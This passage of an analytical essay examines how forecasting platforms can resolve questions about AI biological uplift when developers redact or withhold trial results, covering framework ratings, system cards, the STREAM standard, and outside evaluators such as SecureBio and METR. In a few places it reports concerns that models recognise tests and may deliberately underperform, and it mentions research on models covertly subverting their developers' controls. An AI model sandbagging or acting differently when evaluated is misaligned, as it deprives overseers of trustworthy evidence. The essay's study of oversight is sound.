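Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when players got no repeated feedback, and Farina and Leccese note that it tends to fade as players learn from earlier rounds. Forecasters of uplift trials rarely get such feedback, because they cannot find out that they misread the silence if the result stays secret. But this evidence comes from games with small stakes and simple numbers. A professional forecaster who studies a particular developer may do better than a laboratory volunteer, especially if she knows its record.

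Publication can mislead in a similar way if the sponsor chooses what to publish. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders held up to 50 pieces of evidence and could show at most either one or three. Most chose the most favourable pieces. Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more evidence to choose from, but not sceptical enough. Their errors were about as large for selected evidence as for concealed evidence, and selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

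The example question assumes a single trial, so the developer cannot choose which of several results to publish. If a developer instead ran three independent trials, each with a 30% chance of showing a doubling, the chance that at least one showed it would be 66%, and the chance that at least one did not would be 97%. The developer could nearly always publish a true null result, and a resolver who did not know about the other trials would resolve the question as No.

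### What a resolver has to know first

A resolver can't infer anything from a lack of published results unless she knows that a qualifying trial took place. Ideally, she would also know how many did. She could find this out from a public register of studies, if sponsors used one.

She also needs to know when the trial ended. A trial that finished in January 2028 cannot make the example question resolve Yes, whatever it found. One that finished in early December 2027 may not have been published yet. Suppose the sponsor has released only half of the reports it will eventually publish by the day she looks, and the delay does not depend on the results. The probability of a doubling given silence is then 38%, and it rises towards 72% only as the remaining reports come out.

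The date of a trial also matters when its results are published. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, model a sender who obtains one piece of evidence about a condition that changes over time. The sender may hold back undated good news and later pass it off as fresh. When the evidence is dated, the sender releases good news at once, and bad news only when it is old enough that the condition may have improved. A developer could similarly wait to publish an alarming trial until it has replaced the model tested.

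The publication rule (what the sponsor publishes after each kind of result, and how reliably) is the hardest thing to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI companies on their written commitments to be open about evaluation results, with scores from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, for promising summaries to the public and fuller accounts to others. Google DeepMind, which scored 43%, aimed to tell government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing results. None of the 12 had promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

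The resolver cannot get the 0.4 or the 0.9 from a promise of summaries, and if the sponsor reserves the right to decide case by case, she has almost nothing to calculate with. Even if she knew all these facts, she would have a 72% probability of Yes, but the question requires a Yes or a No. If she entered Yes after every silence, she would be wrong 28% of the time.

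## Summary verdicts published by developers

A developer that keeps its evidence private can still publish a summary verdict, a short statement of its conclusion without the supporting detail. If the verdict answers the forecasting question, the resolver doesn't have to infer an answer from the lack of published findings. But the verdicts developers publish most regularly are ratings under their own safety frameworks, and these ratings usually address a different question.

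### How evidence becomes a rating

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI was still quoting this version's wording for cyberattacks shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

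The company then runs tests meant to indicate whether a model has reached a threshold. It prioritises biological tests, because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, and uses them as indicators for both. A High rating in "Biological and Chemical" can therefore rest on biological tests alone, so it would not settle a question about chemical weapons.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI consults outside experts, but they do not make the decisions.

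Finally, OpenAI publishes the rating in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The card leaves out much of the detail. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes an internal report on the model's safeguards, omitting details that attackers might find useful. The advisory group and the leadership had the internal report when they judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

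A rating also commits the company to act. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and must halt development of a model rated Critical in biology until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. A cautious company may therefore assign a rating before it has proof, because waiting could mean releasing a dangerous model without protection.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent in 2025 was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security measures and restrictions on use. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

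### The precautionary ratings of 2025

Both companies acted before they had proof. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

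A day later, Fortune (2025) stated without that qualification that the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. The same article quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who called the risk "very real" but conceded that the company could not "say for sure" about novices. A resolver who relied on the article's first statement would have entered Yes on a question about uplift that OpenAI had left open.

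The system card could have resolved a question about the rating itself. If a platform had asked in early 2025 whether OpenAI would treat a model as High in biology by the end of the year, the card, which is public and dated, would have been enough to resolve the question as Yes. It would not have been enough if the platform had asked whether OpenAI would *determine that a model had reached* High.

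OpenAI seems to choose its verbs with some care when it classifies a model's capabilities. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, it was still "treating" its models as High in biology but stated that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. The November card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that both new models "meet" the High threshold in biology. If a forecasting question doesn't specify which verb counts, the resolver could have two defensible answers for more than a year.

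The developer also decides when to publish its verdict, and may announce the verdict in advance. OpenAI had said that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and in June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of some successors to o3. A forecaster could reasonably have raised her probability of a High rating substantially that month without learning anything new about what novices can do in a laboratory.

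She would also have needed to know which framework the question referred to. Version 2 broke up OpenAI's Model Autonomy category. Self-improvement kept its own ratings, while two other parts became research topics without High and Critical thresholds. A question written in January 2025 about the Model Autonomy rating would have lost its resolution source by May. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A question should name the framework and its version, and state what happens if the company rewrites it.

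### What a rating reveals about uplift

OpenAI's High threshold differs from the example question on almost every point:

| | High threshold in biology | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| People helped | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with little or no laboratory experience |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Internet access at the time of the trial |
| Task | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | A harmless stand-in workflow |
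| Size of effect | "Meaningful" assistance | At least double the completion rate |
| Basis for the answer | OpenAI's judgement of all its evidence | The result of one randomised trial |

The most important omission from OpenAI's High threshold is the share of novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The threshold also measures uplift against a 2021 baseline. If free AI tools and better websites now help novices as much as a new model does, the model can far exceed that baseline and add nothing to what people can already find. OpenAI could then be right to rate the model High while a trial finds no uplift over the internet.

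A rating might still be useful evidence about the trial, depending on how readily the developer assigns it. Suppose the chance of a doubling is 30%, as in the example, and there are two hypothetical developers. One rates a model High unless it can rule out the danger, and the other does so only once the danger is proven.

| | Chance of a High rating if the trial would find a doubling | Chance if it would not | Probability of a doubling after a High rating | Probability after no High rating |
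|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% | 10% |
| Developer that waits for proof | 0.50 | 0.02 | 91% | 18% |

The first result comes from (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 = 0.34. A High rating from the cautious developer therefore raises the forecast only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.34. A decision *not* to rate a model High would be more informative, but forecasters will seldom see one once the company treats each new flagship as High. The cautious policy is better for safety, but it makes the rating less informative about uplift.

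The scale is also coarse. OpenAI rated its models High in biology in July 2025, July 2026 and November 2026. The SecureBio and RAND researchers found that, over that period, models stopped making several of the mistakes that had held novices back in the laboratory. The scale has no level between High and Critical to record such an improvement.

Ratings for cyberattacks can rest on more direct evidence. In 2026 OpenAI first announced that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, then stated in the GPT-6 Astra card in September that the model meets the Critical threshold. That threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention, so OpenAI could test it without recruiting novices. The company gave the model widely used, well-protected software and allowed its experts to supervise only for safety and validation. OpenAI reported that the model broke into a browser after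 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's protections, and the model took another 12 hours to break into the release itself.

OpenAI withheld the product names and methods because other systems might still be vulnerable. This account would still resolve a question about whether the model could break into a hardened browser unaided, because it specifies the task, the amount of human help and the outcome, and includes a fact that weakened the first result.

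### The GPT-6.2 verdict on new biological threats

OpenAI disclosed much less about one of its biological tests two months later. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the tests used to assess High and Critical biological capabilities from "additional informational assessments". At the end of the biology material, OpenAI summarises a pilot exercise without releasing the findings. Turner (2026) reproduces the passage in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

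OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards. The experts tried to elicit sensitive, non-public information about existing and new biological threats. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for dangerous ideas. They worked in a secure setting, and nobody shared the details outside the testing group. OpenAI explained that the findings could draw attention to harmful biological insights, a risk that Bostrom classes as an attention hazard.

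It then quoted two sentences from the experts' internal report. The experts found that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into creative or new threats.

A resolver can probably accept this quotation as the experts' opinion, because OpenAI presents it as their overall verdict and the two experts would know if it were not. The word "overall" matters because a developer that only wanted a comforting sentence could usually find one. Suppose 50% of such reports are reassuring, 30% are mixed and 20% are alarming, and that a comforting sentence appears in all of the reassuring reports, 80% of the mixed ones and 20% of the alarming ones. Then 36% of comforting quotations would come from mixed or alarming reports. The resolver has only OpenAI's word that this quotation is representative.

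She also does not know whether OpenAI would have published an alarming verdict. That doesn't make the reassuring one less true, but a series of such verdicts could be biased if alarming ones are withheld. The secrecy of the findings is less suspicious, because the group seems to have kept all details to itself as a condition of the work. She may therefore be unable to infer anything from that secrecy about what the experts found.

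The bigger difficulty is that the published verdict covers only the invention of new threats, although the experts also looked for information about existing ones. A resolver cannot infer that the model did badly on existing threats too. The verdict also does not establish whether the model is Critical, because that threshold concerns help for an expert and the exercise imitated someone without expertise. It cannot resolve the example question either, because no novices took part and there was no comparison group.

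Weak performance in a short test may also understate what a model can do, since more persistent or elaborate prompting might have produced better results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, worries that models may deliberately underperform in biological tests. He doubts that GPT-6.2 deserves a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident" that it doesn't. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) offers some outside support for the less alarming view, describing mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability.

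A careful resolver would answer Yes to a question about whether two experts had judged the model weak at inventing threats, but would resolve any question about uplift by its default rule.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

A fuller report would spare the resolver some of this guesswork. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

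- the threat that a test is relevant to, and which results would count for or against a dangerous capability
- how the testers built and graded the test
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the methods used to get the model's best performance
- the model's scores, with their uncertainty
- the scores of human experts, or some other point of comparison
- how the developer reached its overall conclusion, including any notable disagreements and what evidence would have changed its mind

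A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it.

The criterion on what results would mean is particularly useful to a resolver because readers know before the test what each result can establish. In one of the standard's examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on an easy troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, while a score above 60% would be only minor evidence for it.

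McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party. A developer that does this loses no points. This is sensible, but a report can then score well even though the public cannot see the detail a question depends on. The outside party's statement helps a resolver only if it addresses the question's proposition, rather than just confirming that somebody has seen the evidence.

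The first version of the standard covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting it is not enough for uplift studies or red-teaming. The standard grades only the reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test can score well.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Two of them graded most tests independently, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

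Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, which leaves 23 when each set counts once. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Scores for individual tests were lower than these combined figures. For any one test, Gemini's report fully or partly met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4.

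One case shows how an omission could reverse a resolution. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later used the test's recommended format, which is harder and requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A question about whether o3 would beat o1 on this test would resolve No from OpenAI's figures and Yes from SecureBio's.

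The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. The three reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed then available. The researchers' impression is that reporting has since improved.

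### The minimum contents of a verdict

A verdict can be much shorter than a STREAM report and still resolve a question. For the example question, the sponsor could publish this:

> In a randomised trial that ended on 15 October 2027, novices using Model X (1 August 2027 version, misuse safeguards off) completed the planned stand-in workflow at least twice as often as novices using only the internet. At least one novice using the model completed it. We checked the counts against the pass mark set before the trial and are highly confident in them. Nothing we have withheld would change this conclusion.

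A statement that the model at least doubled the completion rate lets the resolver answer Yes without revealing either group's completion rate, the stage at which the model helped, or anything it told participants. If the trial found less than a doubling, the sponsor could say so just as briefly, and the resolver could answer No.

The proposition stated in a summary verdict has to match the question's wording, and a risk level alone doesn't meet that requirement. The model version matters because developers often test several before a release, and a result for one may not hold for the next.

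The sponsor should also state whether the safeguards were on. With safeguards on, a trial may find no uplift because the model refused to help, and that result could change once someone bypasses the refusals. The example question does not specify whether safeguards are on or off, so its author would have to decide which setting counts.

A developer's summary verdict must state its comparison group, because "twice as often" is meaningless without one. It must also use the question's own threshold, so "no significant uplift" is not enough to resolve the question.

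Confidence means slightly different things for different questions. The example question is about what the trial observed, so the sponsor only needs to be confident that it counted correctly and applied the right pass mark. If the question were whether the model *truly* doubles novices' success, the verdict would also need a range of plausible effects or a probability.

In the last sentence of the sample verdict, the sponsor states that nothing withheld would change the conclusion. After stating this, a sponsor cannot honestly report one favourable outcome, even accurately, and leave out another that points the other way. The resolver still has to trust the sponsor, but the sponsor has made a specific claim that anyone with access to the evidence could disprove if it were false.

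## Attestations by outside evaluators with restricted access

A resolver who relies on the sponsor's own verdict has to trust the sponsor. She can rely on that trust less if an outside evaluator publishes an attestation, in which it confirms that it has seen evidence withheld from the public and states what that evidence supports. A forecasting platform can name the attestation as its resolution source, provided the evaluator looked at the right evidence and was free to report its findings.

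### From first access to publication

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped to analyse the Active Site transcripts, also tests OpenAI's models before release. It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its own account on 2 December. A resolver looking for that account on 30 November would not have found it, although SecureBio had finished its work more than two weeks earlier.

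SecureBio publishes the principles it follows when it evaluates models. It asks some companies to cover the cost of testing, accepts no money from others, and discloses which companies pay. It never takes funding that depends on the results. It chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, because an attacker might get around both. The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal.

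SecureBio tested one version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the automatic filters that screen biological conversations, another with no safeguards at all, and others with full public protections. On one benchmark of dangerous requests, earlier models had refused every request even with the filters off, but the first filter-free version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. The versions with full protections refused every request throughout, so testing only those would have missed the failure. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. SecureBio published both the original failure and the fix.

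SecureBio had tested other OpenAI models earlier in the year. Its report on GPT-5.5 covers eight days of access in April, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers OpenAI's summer flagship.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access from 2 to 9 April 2026 | Capability tests before the limited release of 26 June 2026; safeguard test after it | Access from 26 October 2026; final report on 13 November |
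| Versions tested | Two pre-release versions, filters off | Launch candidate, filters off; a version with no safeguards | Filters off; no safeguards; full safeguards |
| Score on a virology test | 52% | About 54% | About 61% |
| Human experts on that test | Model beat every expert | Model beat every expert | Model far above the median expert, at about 22% |
| Main conclusion | Potential to help expert attackers plan remains a critical concern | Highly capable on every biology test; refused 66% of high-risk prompts | No step change in capability; an early gap in refusals, since closed |

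Many of the experts answered only some of the questions, so the comparison with them is less exact than it appears. On a test of very rare biological knowledge, one expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions.

Comparisons between models need care too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the rare-knowledge test, which SecureBio said was about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but its pre-release version had scored 53.2%. SecureBio presumably used a different version or set-up for the later comparison. A question about whether the new model would beat the old one by ten points would resolve No using the nine-point gap and Yes using the 53.2% score. A working group on biological evaluations, described by NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, starts from the principle that a result applies to a specified system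 tested under a specified procedure. The system includes the model and its settings, tools and safeguards.

### Why none of these reports settles the example question

SecureBio measured how well the models answer knowledge questions and perform tasks on a computer, and what they refuse. It recruited no novices, had no internet-only group and ran no laboratory workflow, so none of the three reports could resolve the example question.

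SecureBio's scientists judged that GPT-5.5's tendency to give high-level rather than practical answers probably limits uplift for novices, though the model may still help experienced people. They also wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both good and harmful uses. Although these statements use the word "uplift", they are informed opinions from specialists who had talked to the models, and they would resolve only a question about what SecureBio's experts believed.

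A resolver cannot infer uplift from test scores. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on SecureBio's virology test, about twice the median expert's score. But in Active Site's laboratory, novices using models from roughly that period did no better on the core workflow than novices using only the internet.

The example question needs a different kind of outside check. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments distinguishes assessors who apply their own methods to a model, as SecureBio does, from those who confirm the developer's work. Confirmation can mean rerunning the tests, reviewing the method, or checking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Anyone is unlikely to repeat a laboratory trial that took a team more than a year, but an attester could recount the results. She would need each participant's group and pass-or-fail result, the pass mark set before the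 trial, and the model's name and version.

The Forum warns that reviewing a method will not catch mistakes made while carrying it out, so reading the protocol would not be enough. With the individual records, an outside evaluator could notice if the sponsor had lowered a pass mark after the fact, as Active Site openly did for one task, or if the answer changed with the choice of outcome, as it did in the small Los Alamos pilot. This check takes a few days and would not require access to the conversations in which the model gave its best advice.

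### AEF-1 and material redactions

SecureBio's principles build on AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. As SecureBio applies it, the standard requires an evaluator to obtain enough access, disclose its funding and other conflicts of interest, keep control of its methods and conclusions, and publish enough detail for readers to interpret the results. If the evaluator thinks its access was inadequate, it must say so in the public report.

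The two versions of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested still had their safety training. They refused so many tasks in one protein-design benchmark that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest, and a low score on that benchmark would have been poor evidence of low ability.

The rules on sensitive information matter most to a resolver. SecureBio removes hazardous material, which it identifies by checking against the topics that models should refuse under its BioTIER benchmark, by consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or both. The developer can ask for protected intellectual property to be removed, but it has no authority to hide performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it must say whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

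This duty is the most valuable part of the standard for forecasting, but "materially affect" can mean either that the conclusion depends on the removed evidence or that seeing the evidence could change a reader's answer. Suppose an attester to the example trial removes both completion rates and reports only that the ratio was at least two. Her conclusion depends heavily on the rates, but a reader who saw them would reach the same answer. If she instead reports a doubling on the first attempt and removes the fact that it disappeared after the second, a reader who saw everything might well reach a different answer. Only the second redaction is unacceptable to a resolver, so an attester should give the same assurance as the sample verdict, that nothing withheld would change the answer.

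SecureBio undertakes to publish its own report or statement "where public disclosure is appropriate". That condition is reasonable for an organisation that handles dangerous biology, but it means SecureBio might publish nothing if a result were alarming enough. The resolver would then again have to decide how to interpret the lack of a statement.

### METR's reviews of what Anthropic removed

METR has assessed a developer's redactions as well as reporting on its own. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models might take harmful actions on their own initiative, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). These reports don't cover biological uplift, but the method would transfer easily to reports that do.

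The fullest example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged the redactions on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the reasons Anthropic gave were sound
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in openness
- whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report

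Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth, and could have released part of one passage with little downside. But it judged that disclosing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, and that the removed material had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

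A resolver who reads this learns what kind of information is missing and whether it matters, but not the information itself. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind several of Anthropic's claims.

METR disclosed, however, that its check on redactions did not cover everything Anthropic had told it. Some information appeared only in private correspondence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included each item in the report. One item concerned an experiment on how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The experiment's method was flawed, and the model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. Learning this made METR slightly less concerned about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. A check confined to redacted passages would have missed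 this information because it was never in the report. An attestation about an uplift trial should therefore cover all the relevant evidence the evaluator saw, wherever it came from.

A redaction statement can be a single sentence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote only that no additional redacted information from any of the companies had been important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

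METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, conducting about fifteen interviews and taking no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

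A platform could easily use that document to resolve a question about METR's estimate. A question about the true rate of improvement would be harder to resolve, because METR was very unsure and outsiders cannot examine most of what it saw.

An accompanying outside review can add to a developer's verdict. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central figure was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's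 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording was defensible, and 1.97 is less than two. But a reader who saw only that wording would have been far more confident of a No than the people who had seen the evidence.

### Who could redact, delay or block in late 2026

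Anthropic formalised the METR team's position inside the company on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for the team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biology specialist SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

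A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit, investigates model behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine the models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

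Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

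| Evaluator and developer | What the developer may remove | What it may delay or block |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information | No veto over METR's reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | May ask for a delay; some information from staff needs its confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | May ask for a delay; no results on internal-only models |

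All three evaluators can tell the public if redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

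*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms under which Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only for released models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The limit on publication would worry a forecaster most, because if the same rule applied to an uplift trial, whether a result could be published would depend on what it was, even if nobody intended to hide it. If the sponsor learned that a model doubled novices' performance, it could decide for that reason not to release the model, and the finding could not be published. A model that gave novices no help would be released, and its result could be published.

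The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may bring in more attesters. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under the Accord. But a pledge to hire an auditor leaves open who may redact or delay the auditor's report and whether the public sees any of it. A platform should wait for the contracts before naming one of these auditors as a resolution source.

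The existing arrangements also don't focus on AI uplift. METR's work inside Anthropic concerned how fast AI was speeding up research, and OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An evaluator could spend months inside a developer without seeing the result of an uplift trial run there, and could not casually mention that the trial existed. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know the details of work on unreleased models, including the timetable and the developer's identity, and that they use code names for the work.

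Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a format that would suit forecasters better. Embedded evaluators would try to verify or falsify each of the developer's stated safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this pattern with four claims, including one that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A developer could add a claim about an uplift trial to such a list, using the exact words of the forecasting question, and the evaluator's verdict on that claim would resolve the question.

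### How much assurance a question needs

Attestations differ in how much they take on trust from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make this difference visible:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
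| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

If the sponsor is honest and ran only one trial, an attester can answer the example question at AAL-1 by recounting the records. If the sponsor might have run three trials and shown her the most convenient one, she would also have to check the company's budgets, laboratory bookings and staff for signs of the others, which is closer to AAL-2. No auditor can yet rule out that a sponsor has forged its records.

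Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because developers constantly change their systems. Expiry matters a great deal for a claim that a model is safe to use, but much less for the example question, because changes the developer makes to the model in November don't alter what a trial found in October 2027.

### The Gujarat experiment

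An attester with access can still misreport, and the best evidence on this comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these arrangements for a random half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

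Under the old arrangements, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit, and the plants they audited later polluted less. Some of the same firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so replacing bad auditors with good ones doesn't fully explain the change.

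AI evaluation resembles the old system in some ways. The developer generally chooses the evaluator, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access, and may reasonably fear losing it after an unfavorable report. No second evaluator routinely checks a random sample of the first one's work.

AI evaluators also differ greatly from Gujarat's auditors, which were commercial firms competing for small fees and reporting to a regulator that could not easily tell who was lying. AI evaluators are few, prominent and often nonprofit, and a false attestation could ruin one. They also publish findings unwelcome to developers. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts when the best models refused over 90%, and METR publicly disputed whether Anthropic had stayed below its warning threshold. It would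 be unreasonable to assume that these organisations miss most of what the Gujarat auditors missed. But the experiment does show how much reports of a simple physical quantity can change depending on who pays the auditors and whether their work might be rechecked. It gives less guidance on which reform to copy first, because the researchers introduced them together.

Brundage and colleagues ask for several measures along these lines, including standard terms that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, new ways of paying for audits, and a body to audit the auditors. For an uplift trial, the easiest measure to adopt is probably the repeat reading, in which someone the sponsor did not choose recounts the records of a few trials picked at random.

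### What an attester's errors do to a resolution

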